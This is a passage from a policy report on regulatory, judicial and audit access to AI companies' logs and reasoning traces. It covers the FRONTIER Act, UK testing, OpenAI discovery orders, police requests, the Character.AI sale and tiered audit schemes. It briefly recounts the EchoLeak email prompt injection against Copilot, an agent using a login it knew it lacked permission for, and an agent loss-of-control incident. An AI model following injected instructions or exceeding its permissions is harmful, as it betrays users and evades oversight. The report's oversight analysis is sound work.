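Officials can test a new model for 30 days without seeing any records of what it has done, such as transcripts from its training or internal use. The public can't check whether the framework also covers such records, because the administration won't publish it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that organisations from the left and the right had jointly asked for the framework's release.

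The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would replace some of this with law. It would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe one had occurred. Loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. However, the bill's definitions section doesn't define "loss of control", and a company could argue that it never lost control of agents it was able to shut down.

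Officials would get most other records through private verifiers. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The verifier would have a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, including those concerning internal use. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time. This improves on the evaluation agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI, where the company sees the report first. The verifier would also have to describe any material limits on its access.

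The Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security and the Attorney General could then request the full report and its "supporting materials", a phrase the section doesn't define. If a verifier read 3,000 transcripts on the company's machines and took notes on 40, the company could argue that only the notes are supporting materials. Congress could settle this by requiring the verifier to list every dataset it relied on and the company to preserve them all.

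Smaller developers that spend at least $1 billion would need only an annual compliance audit. The developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor without notes could easily confuse one transcript with another when writing the report.

The bill would also replace state rules on incident reports and audits. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws, which should include consumer protection laws like Alabama's.

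Congress has not passed the bill, which its sponsors introduced on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models during tests (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By September 17, committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Justice Department's December memorandum suggests that federal prosecutors can ask how well a company kept its records, but until a bill passes, no federal AI regulator has a general right to read them.

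### Britain's voluntary system

The UK's AI Security Institute probably has more experience reading reasoning traces than any other public body. Its replay of the Mythos 5 attack shows what a government team can do with traces, a working model and enough time, but the institute has no legal right to any of these.

In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing, Semafor reported. The same day, the company promised "wide-ranging access" to the organisation that had investigated OpenAI. Anthropic was free to choose its reviewer, and the British government could do little except object. On December 3, a Foreign Office minister, Chris Elmore, told an MP that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". His answer, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), doesn't explain what happens when a company refuses.

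The chair of the House of Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked the AI minister on September 4 whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what rules there were for reporting incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. Its announcement, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), lists mandatory testing and incident reports among the possible questions.

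The business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, later asked Anthropic for METR's October report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, without the company's redactions. He made the request on November 27, and Anthropic refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) repeated the company's earlier argument that the missing material could help competitors, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

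Byrne replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepts that there is a case for not publishing the material, but argues that this is no reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Byrne has the better argument on principle, because a rival can't copy Anthropic's methods from a report that only a few MPs have read. But he doesn't explain in his letter how the committee would keep the report secret, and Anthropic has some reason to worry. In 2018, another Commons committee forced a visiting American businessman to hand over internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and then published them. Parliamentary privilege protected the committee from legal action in Britain.

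A supervised reading at Anthropic's London office would be a sensible compromise. MPs could read the report without taking copies, and METR could explain which missing evidence mattered most. If Anthropic still refuses, the committee can formally order people in the UK to produce papers. But it has little power to punish anyone who ignores the order, and even less power over a company based in San Francisco.

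### What compulsory powers would add, and what could go wrong

The case for compulsory access is strongest for records of internal use and testing, because they often involve a company's most capable models and nobody outside the company has a copy of the records. Arnold and Llerena also warn that when disclosure is voluntary, a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. A legal duty to disclose would treat both alike. It would also help legislators, who have had little success without one. Mission Local reported that members of Congress demanded key records of the Hugging Face incident from OpenAI "to little avail".

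Surveillance is a much greater risk with customer chats. An official with a broad right to inspect logs could look up what a journalist or a political opponent had asked a chatbot and call the search a safety check. The risk grows if intelligence agencies run the reviews, which the White House was considering in May, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). An agency that collects foreign intelligence would have an obvious interest in foreign users' chats.

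A statute can avoid most of this by treating the two kinds of record differently. A safety regulator could have a right to transcripts of tests and internal use, which contain little personal data. For customer chats, it could start with totals and de-identified samples and need a judge's approval to identify anyone. The statute should also stop the regulator from passing chats to the police or tax authorities for unrelated investigations. Otherwise, people would have to assume that anything they typed into a chatbot could reach any part of the government.

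Hackers can also steal records from governments. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A regulator that collected attack transcripts from every AI company would be an even more tempting target than METR. It could reduce the risk by reading most records on the companies' premises and copying only what it needed as evidence. But an inspector who suspects a company of altering its logs can't rely on that company's computers, so the law should also allow inspectors to take copies immediately.

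The third difficulty is a shortage of people who can understand the records. A state consumer protection office is unlikely to have anyone on staff who has analysed agent transcripts, or to have the computing budget that the investigators at OpenAI needed. Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the resources and expertise for matters of national security. They expect governments to rely partly on outside auditors. The EU can appoint experts under Article 92, and the FRONTIER Act would have companies pay for verifiers.

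It would also help if governments shared what they learn with each other, but some states restrict this. Arnold and Llerena are puzzled by laws that limit the sharing of information about internal use, since a report about a dangerous unreleased model is of little use if it stays with an Illinois agency that can't act on it.

Regulators should have access to test transcripts despite these risks, but the risks are good reasons to begin with a narrow power and a team that can use it. Penalties should apply to withholding, altering or destroying records, not to the mere presence of an alarming sentence in a reasoning trace. Penalizing alarming sentences would encourage companies to train models to produce presentable traces.

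### Whether the public can request the records

Once a government holds a transcript, a journalist or a competitor may ask for it under public records law. The U.S. Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers records that a federal agency has obtained and controls, even if a private company created them. It would normally cover a transcript that OpenAI sent to the Commerce Department. The department could withhold all or part of the transcript under one of the law's exemptions, which include exemptions for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, personal privacy, and classified material.

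The exemptions fit attack instructions less well. FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not use an exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold maps and data about explosives stored at a base. An agency might still withhold an attack transcript as commercial information or classify it, but it would be safer for Congress to include a FOIA exemption in any law requiring companies to hand over the records.

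The FRONTIER Act contains a narrow public records exemption. It covers verifiers' reports and supporting materials that reach the Under Secretary under section 5, but doesn't mention copies that go to the Attorney General. Incident reports fall under section 4, which restricts who inside the department may read them but has no matching exemption. California was more thorough and exempted SB 53's incident reports from its public records law.

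If officials read the records at the company and leave without copies, there may be no agency records for the public to request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that data held by a private organization did not become an agency record merely because the agency had a right to obtain it. Reading records on site protects secrets from hackers and FOIA requests, but it also makes it harder for the public to find out whether the regulator did its job. A law that allows such visits should require the regulator to publish how many it made, what kinds of records it read and what it concluded.

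European and British law are similar. The EU's rules on access to documents cover documents that its institutions receive, with exceptions to protect commercial interests and investigations unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information that a public body received in confidence. It also exempts information whose release would harm commercial interests, unless the public interest favours disclosure.

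The media lawyer Steve Zansberg argues in an article excerpted by Reason that when officials use AI models for public business, their prompts and the outputs should generally count as public records. Texas's transportation department has released employees' ChatGPT conversations, while the US housing department refused a request for chats used in making policy. As of September 2026, no court had published a decision on whether such conversations are public records.

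A regulator would almost certainly use a model to read a company's transcripts. Its prompts and the model's answers could count as public records and could quote passages that the company handed over in confidence. The regulator should store the prompts and answers under the same restrictions as the transcripts, and keep them long enough for someone to check how it reached its findings.

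## Answering courts, police and litigants

A newspaper that can't get an AI company's logs through a public records request may get them by suing the company. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand the other's records in a process called discovery, and a judge settles any disputes. Publishers suing OpenAI in New York have used discovery to win orders for roughly 108 million ChatGPT logs. No outside evaluator has reported getting customer chats on that scale.

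### What a judge has to decide

In federal civil cases, a party can demand a record only if it is relevant to a claim or defence and the demand is proportionate to the needs of the case. Police and bankruptcy cases have their own tests.

| Route | What someone has to decide first | Who gets the records |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery in a civil lawsuit | A judge, if the sides disagree: are the records relevant and worth the burden? | The other side's lawyers and experts |
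| Police warrant | A judge: is there probable cause to expect evidence of a crime? | Police and prosecutors |
| Report by the AI company | The company: is the user about to hurt someone? | Police |
| Bankruptcy sale | A judge: does the sale fit the privacy policy, and if not, can it still go ahead? | The buyer |

A record's value for detecting misalignment normally doesn't affect these decisions. Suppose the supplier in the roofing case sues over the duplicate payment. The database results are relevant because they show two payments of $4,180. The agent's remark that it lacked permission to use Tom's password doesn't affect who owes the money, so the roofing company could probably leave it out. If Tom sued over the use of his login, the same remark would be central evidence.

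The danger of releasing a record isn't a standard test for disclosure either. If hackers broke into a hospital through its backup software and the hospital sued the software's maker, the full transcript of an AI agent carrying out the same attack might be one of the most relevant documents in the case. The judge could restrict who reads it, but might not realise it contains a working attack unless someone said so.

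### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organisations later joined it, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The publishers wanted ChatGPT logs so they could see how often it reproduced their journalism. They worried that people who used the chatbot to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete their chats.

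At a hearing in January 2025, OpenAI resisted what it called a "carte blanche, preserve everything request", citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, according to *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (2025). On May 13, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles pre-trial disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a privacy law might require deletion. Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and the outputs of paying API customers.

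OpenAI's duty to save new chats did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. Customers who had only a promise of deletion lost that protection for almost five months. The duty ended in the autumn of 2025, with some exceptions, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

The order was broader than the publishers needed. They could have used a random sample to find out whether deleted chats differed from the rest. If a service deletes 50 million chats a day, keeping one in 1,000 would save 50,000 a day, or nearly 7 million from mid-May to the end of September. That would be plenty to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduced articles, and 99.9% of the deletions could have gone ahead.

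### Why OpenAI couldn't hand over only the matches

In July 2025 the publishers asked for 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, and the publishers accepted but said they would keep asking for more, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that OpenAI drew the sample at random from logs dated December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business, education and API customers.

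OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued that 99.99% of the logs had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant chats out of 20 million.

Wang rejected this proposal on November 7. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that she questioned why OpenAI had paid to de-identify the whole sample if it never meant to produce it. She also found that logs without the publishers' content could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Fair use is the American copyright doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

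Wang's reasoning makes sense statistically. If ChatGPT reproduced articles in only 2,000 of 20 million chats, the low rate could help OpenAI, but the publishers couldn't check that rate without seeing the other chats. A keyword search would also miss a chat that closely paraphrased an article without naming the newspaper. METR needs random transcripts as well as flagged ones for the same reason.

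District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, a summary of press coverage, reports the court's view that no case law requires a judge to choose the least burdensome method. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls. Stein distinguished it because nobody disputed that OpenAI owned the logs, and because users had submitted their chats voluntarily. This answers the wiretap comparison well, but users did not volunteer their chats to a newspaper's lawyers.

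National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) suggests that OpenAI expected to control what its logs revealed by offering them in anonymised form. A company in the same position should settle how the other side will use a sample of logs before agreeing on the sample's size.

### How well the safeguards protect users

The judges relied on the reduced number of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties may use the material. When Wang refused to reconsider in December, she said OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk despite these protections, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

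The limit on the number of logs didn't last. On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. They came from two collections, of 78 million and 10 million. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her instruction that the two sides agree on how to de-identify the logs. If the collections don't overlap with the first sample, the total is 108 million, or 90% of the 120 million that OpenAI had resisted producing.

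De-identification has a poor record. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, replacing their names with numbers. Within days, New York Times reporters had used one woman's searches to find her. Language models have since made re-identification much easier. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues found that models could infer details such as a person's location or income from Reddit comments with up to 85% accuracy. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li used widely available models with web search on 24 interviews that scientists had given to an Anthropic chatbot. The models linked six of the interviews to specific scientific publications, and in some cases to a single person.

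The ChatGPT sample should be harder to attack than either of those datasets. AOL grouped each person's searches together, so readers could combine clues. OpenAI's sample contained about 0.5% of its preserved conversations, according to The AI Report, so someone with 200 saved chats would have had one in it on average. Scientists discussing their research are also unusually easy to trace. But a single chat can be enough to identify a user who pasted in a CV or described a dispute with a named employer, and an automated filter will miss some of these details.

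An independent tester could measure the risk by trying to name the people in a random sample of de-identified chats. If the tester failed on all of 3,000 chats, the true rate of identifiable chats could still be as high as 0.1%, or 108,000 of the 108 million. A test for a release this large would therefore need a far bigger sample and would have to rely mostly on AI.

Removing more detail also destroys evidence. Ten days after Stein cited de-identification as a protection, Wang called the extent of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and remove less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). News articles are full of names and places, so a filter that removes all of them can make a copied article unrecognisable. A better filter would keep names that appear in published articles on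 the same subject and remove the rest.

The protective order is probably the strongest safeguard. Such orders often reserve the most sensitive material for outside lawyers and their experts. Under those terms, the newspapers' reporters could not search the chats for stories, and the court could punish a lawyer who tried to identify a user. But the order can't prevent a break-in at a law firm, and many people may need access because the litigation combines 16 lawsuits.

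Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objects that nobody asked or notified the users. Consulting millions of people would be hard, but a judge could appoint a lawyer to argue on their behalf. OpenAI argued for the users' privacy, but it also had a commercial interest in keeping the logs from the publishers.

The lawyers could also have read the chats on machines controlled by OpenAI. The publishers' experts had already searched training data this way, on virtual computers that OpenAI provided, but in November 2024 OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of the experts' search results. A neutral company approved by both sides could host the chats instead.

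### The accusations against OpenAI

In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Sizov (2026) reported in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* that an OpenAI engineer had allegedly testified in April that the collection of 78 million chats existed before the Times sued. OpenAI had allegedly already anonymised those chats and used them to study infringement.

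If this is true, OpenAI spent two years complaining about the burden of preparing logs while it already had a large set prepared. The publishers also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of outputs after they sued and replaced millions of logs in the sample they had requested. These are one side's claims, and OpenAI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the motion.

Anyone negotiating access should ask the company early for a signed list of the datasets it already has, including those it made for internal research. The Hugging Face investigators faced a milder form of the problem before OpenAI gave them the larger set of transcripts.

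In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). A victory for OpenAI would not undo the disclosure, because the publishers' lawyers could already have read the chats they received.

### When police ask for chats

Police often don't have to ask an AI company for a suspect's conversations, because they can find them on the suspect's phone. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) summarises a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. The real number is likely higher, since much of the evidence from investigations and lawsuits never becomes public.

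OpenAI's policy in the United States is to require a warrant before giving police the content of chats, while a subpoena can be enough for account details. OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

Police usually know whose records they want, but *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes an American child safety case in which they had only prompts that a suspect had shared with an undercover officer in an anonymous chat. The government asked OpenAI which user had typed them. Abdalla considers that request appropriately limited but warns that the method could be misused.

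The danger of searching for every account that entered a particular prompt depends on how unusual the prompt is. An odd poem might lead to one account, while a question about how long a body takes to decompose could lead to thousands of novelists, students and worried relatives. Before approving such a search, a judge could require the company to report the number of matching accounts without naming them, and reject the request if there are too many.

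Agents expose even more data to a search. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that tools connected to email and browsers may have access to private messages, screenshots and logins, Abdalla reports. A warrant for the bookkeeper's account in the roofing case could turn up details of Tom's surgery and his password. The warrant should specify the dates and the suspected crime, and the company could redact other people's details unless police show they need them.

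### When the company reports a user

OpenAI may also contact law enforcement without a request if staff reviewing flagged chats find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

TechSpot describes a Florida case in which a ChatGPT user repeatedly wrote about plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to local police. The police identified the woman and found that the user had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation. The messages made the threat much more credible than the chats alone, which might have been fantasy.

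Reviewers can also fail to alert police when they should. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 over messages about gun violence and had considered contacting police, but decided the case did not meet its threshold for doing so. A lower threshold might have helped in this case. But with a lower threshold, police would also go to the homes of more people who were writing fiction or venting, and some of those visits could end badly.

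No judge reviews OpenAI's reports about users before the company sends them to the authorities. OpenAI has not said how often it reports threats, but it does publish figures for child sexual abuse material, which American companies must report to a national clearinghouse when they find it. It made 75,027 such reports in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's reports therefore probably expose far more users to the authorities than police requests do.

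Companies should publish the number of threat reports they make and, where police will tell them, how many involved a real threat. They should also record why they decided not to report someone, so that a later investigator can tell a reasonable mistake from carelessness.

### Whether a chat can be privileged

People who ask a chatbot about a legal case generally lack the protection that usually keeps conversations with a lawyer out of court. In one case TechSpot describes, a teenager who had sued several social media companies asked ChatGPT what his father meant by a remark about a settlement, and the companies' lawyers obtained his chat history. One of his own lawyers said the messages did not affect the outcome.

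The best-known ruling on whether AI chats are privileged is *United States v. Heppner*, from February 2026. A man charged with fraud had used Claude to prepare material about his defence, and Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that the material was not privileged. Claude isn't a lawyer, the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use it, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose chats to third parties, including the government.

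In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over her ChatGPT material. The judge relied on work product protection, which covers preparation for a lawsuit, and held that she had not forfeited it by using ChatGPT because doing so did not show the material to her opponent. The two rulings give some guidance to people with court cases, but none to people who ask a chatbot about an illness or a marriage.

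In 2025 posts that Willison quotes, Sam Altman suggested a broader "AI privilege" and said that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or doctor. The case for it is strong where people treat a chatbot as a confidant and would otherwise avoid asking for help. But chatbots don't owe users the professional duties that lawyers and doctors owe their clients. A full privilege could also block access to what the model said, which might be the main evidence that it encouraged a suicide or helped plan a crime.

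Legislators could avoid this by barring the use of users' messages against them in some kinds of cases, while keeping the model's replies available in cases against the company. This would not separate the two perfectly, since replies often repeat the question. The protection would also need exceptions for serious crimes, as the Florida case shows.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

The owner of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It then put its business up for sale to pay its creditors. The assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) adds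 that each chat came with the user's profile and internet address, and with risk scores for users the company had flagged. Some users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

The company's privacy policy told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" because other parts suggested that the company could sell at least some chats. The chatbot, however, answered "Not without your explicit permission" when someone asked whether it would share their conversation.

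Under American bankruptcy law, a company whose policy forbids such a transfer can still make it if a judge approves, after an independent ombudsman has had the chance to advise on privacy. The judge must also find that no one has shown the sale would break other laws. At the urging of several states, the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and the government chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

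The states had asked early on for nine specific protections, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the 48-page form for bidders included none of them. On November 23, a coalition of 42 attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to follow the privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could sell the data again. They also complained that the company had disclosed its safety failures to bidders but not to the court, the states or its users.

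Character.AI had disclosed only one bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was one day old when the company picked it. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, reported that Character.AI later identified the bidder's backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The ombudsman and the Justice Department's office then dropped their objections to making Smirks and Pangs the lead bidder, according to Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

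Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, as the company announced on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). That is roughly $1.50 per American account, though the price also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. Disney is paying $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

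The company says user data is moving with the platform so that users can keep their characters and chat histories, and that it isn't selling the data to a data buyer. It also says the accounts of users under 18 are excluded from the sale. Excluding them meets one of the states' main demands, but it won't help a 15-year-old whom the company has recorded as an adult. The company doesn't explain in its announcement what will happen to the minors' chats. If it deletes them, families could lose evidence of what the characters told their children.

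The argument about continuity is fair for active users. But the service had about 12 million monthly users worldwide, so at least 9 million of the American accounts probably go unused in a typical month. The court could allow the company to transfer a user's chats only after the user logs in and accepts the new owner's terms, and require it to delete the rest after a deadline, except for anything needed as evidence. The buyer says it is committed to high privacy standards, so it should not object to the judge writing them into the sale order.

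In a bankruptcy, the judge can block a sale or attach conditions to it. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) therefore went too far when she compared bankruptcy to a free way out of privacy obligations, in a remark quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. But a company that has run out of money has little reason to defend its former users, who may never learn of the hearing. Business customers could protect themselves with a contract that requires the provider to delete their logs before any sale.

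### Raw reasoning traces in court

No court appears to have ordered an AI company to hand over raw reasoning traces in a published ruling. The copyright orders probably captured few of them, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, about two months before the end of the period covered by the 20 million logs. The other 88 million logs predate the filter, which OpenAI reportedly introduced soon after the Times sued. Alabama's subpoena is broad enough to cover raw traces, but the attorney general issued it without a court order, and no court has publicly ruled on whether OpenAI must comply.

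A future plaintiff could easily show that a trace is relevant. If parents sued over a chatbot's advice to their child, they would want to know whether the model had inferred the user's age before it answered. The answer might appear only in the trace. They should request the trace explicitly, because a company could argue that an order for "output log data" covers only what the user saw.

The company would probably object that its traces are trade secrets. Judges already handle similar objections to disclosing source code by letting the other side's experts inspect it under strict conditions. The same approach could work for the traces of one user's conversations. A demand for millions of traces would be harder to justify, given the risk of distillation and the dangerous material in some of them. In that case, the judge could appoint a neutral expert to search the traces at the company and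 give the lawyers only the relevant passages.

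## Comparing tiered access schemes

Tiered access gives different readers different parts of the records under different conditions. In a simple form, a neutral expert searches traces for a judge and sees far more than the lawyers, who receive selected passages. Researchers have published more elaborate schemes, but most set levels of access to the model and barely cover the stored records of what it has done.

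### Levels of access to the model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes three levels of access from software testing and adds two of its own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Level | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send the model prompts and read its outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal workings, such as the probability the model gave each word |
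| De facto white-box | Run any test on the internal workings through the company's servers, but not copy the model |
| White-box | Inspect, copy and retrain the whole model |
| Outside-the-box | Study how the company built and uses the model, through its training data, source code and internal test results |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between black-box and white-box access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor with black-box access can look for cases where a model answers conservatives and liberals differently, but can't try every conversation. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal activity differs at all when a user reveals their politics. If it doesn't, the model is very unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics.

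Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, which is compatible with the view that a rigorous audit requires more. In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says the level of access needed depends on the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to determine whether a system discriminates unlawfully, while other questions require far more.

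Stored logs fit best under outside-the-box access, but Casper and colleagues don't give them a separate level. They wrote eight months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, when few companies had long agent transcripts to share.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels that combine access to the model, information about it and time to study it. Each level includes everything in the level below.

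| Level | Access to the model | Information about the company's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, outputs, raw reasoning traces, and versions without safeguards | Assertions about the results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Word probabilities; retraining on the evaluator's data | Detailed descriptions of the methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All internal workings | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

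They believe these levels match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Companies have often given evaluators much less time. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An evaluator at AL1 can read the raw traces that its own prompts produce, but needs AL3 to read transcripts of the company's tests. None of the levels lists transcripts of customer use or of the company's internal use. The Hugging Face investigation doesn't fit the scheme. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 raw transcripts from an internal test, which would belong in AL3, but the investigators couldn't send the main model any prompts, which even AL1 allows. An agreement should specify access to records and access to the model separately, because an evaluator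 can have extensive access to records with little access to the model.

### Schemes that cover logs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks whole audits by how much confidence they can support. Of its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), all but the lowest include logs.

| Level | Logs the auditor receives | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
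| AAL-1 | None listed, apart from traces produced in the auditor's tests | Undisclosed systems; gaps between written policy and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training and testing logs | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
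| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. METR's current work at Anthropic probably falls between AAL-2 and AAL-3. The work is continuous and gives METR access much like an employee's, but METR has no authority to examine whatever it likes. The cost estimates, which Brundage and colleagues call highly uncertain, may be too low for audits that involve a lot of reading. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits during six days on site, excluding salaries.

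Ezell and colleagues propose that after an agent causes harm, the incident report should include a redacted log or only the log's non-sensitive parts, such as tool results that reveal nothing about the user. The company would keep the complete log, including the reasoning trace, and show it to investigators on request. It would keep logs longer where an incident is more likely or could do more damage, for example when an agent can make purchases from a user's account.

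They apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories explained what happened but not why the model followed the instructions. It may have mistaken them for the user's, or recognised them as suspicious and followed them anyway. An investigator would need the reasoning trace to tell which happened, and the two failures need different fixes. The proposal's weakness is that someone must decide who counts as an investigator and which requests the company may refuse.

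*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) divides auditors by the access they need. Generalists read policies and governance records on ordinary company systems. Technical evaluators read test logs and the forensic records of security incidents in a clean room, a computer environment with no outside network, clipboard or screen capture. The paper also suggests limiting how long evaluators can inspect hidden reasoning traces and how many they can request, as OpenAI did when Apollo Research tested o3 and o4-mini.

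Such a limit makes bulk copying harder, but it can also make rare misbehaviour impossible to find. An evaluator allowed to open 200 traces a day will see only 4,000 in four working weeks. A better rule would limit what leaves the clean room but let the evaluator's software read as much as it can inside.

*TRUST* (2025) instead splits each reasoning trace into segments, which several auditors judge separately. The auditors can be people, language models or simpler programs, and they don't know which company the trace came from. Splitting protects trade secrets because no auditor has to see the whole trace. But in the roofing case, one auditor might read that the agent lacked permission to use the password and another that it was logging in, and neither segment proves much alone. Splitting is better suited to checking a mathematical argument step by step than to working out what an agent was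 doing.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can generally replace another, because some hidden flaws are very hard to find from outside, even with the full training data. But they accept that deeper access to the model could partly make up for a shorter evaluation.

Goyal and colleagues tested such exchanges in simulated audits by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. A larger probe represented more computing power.

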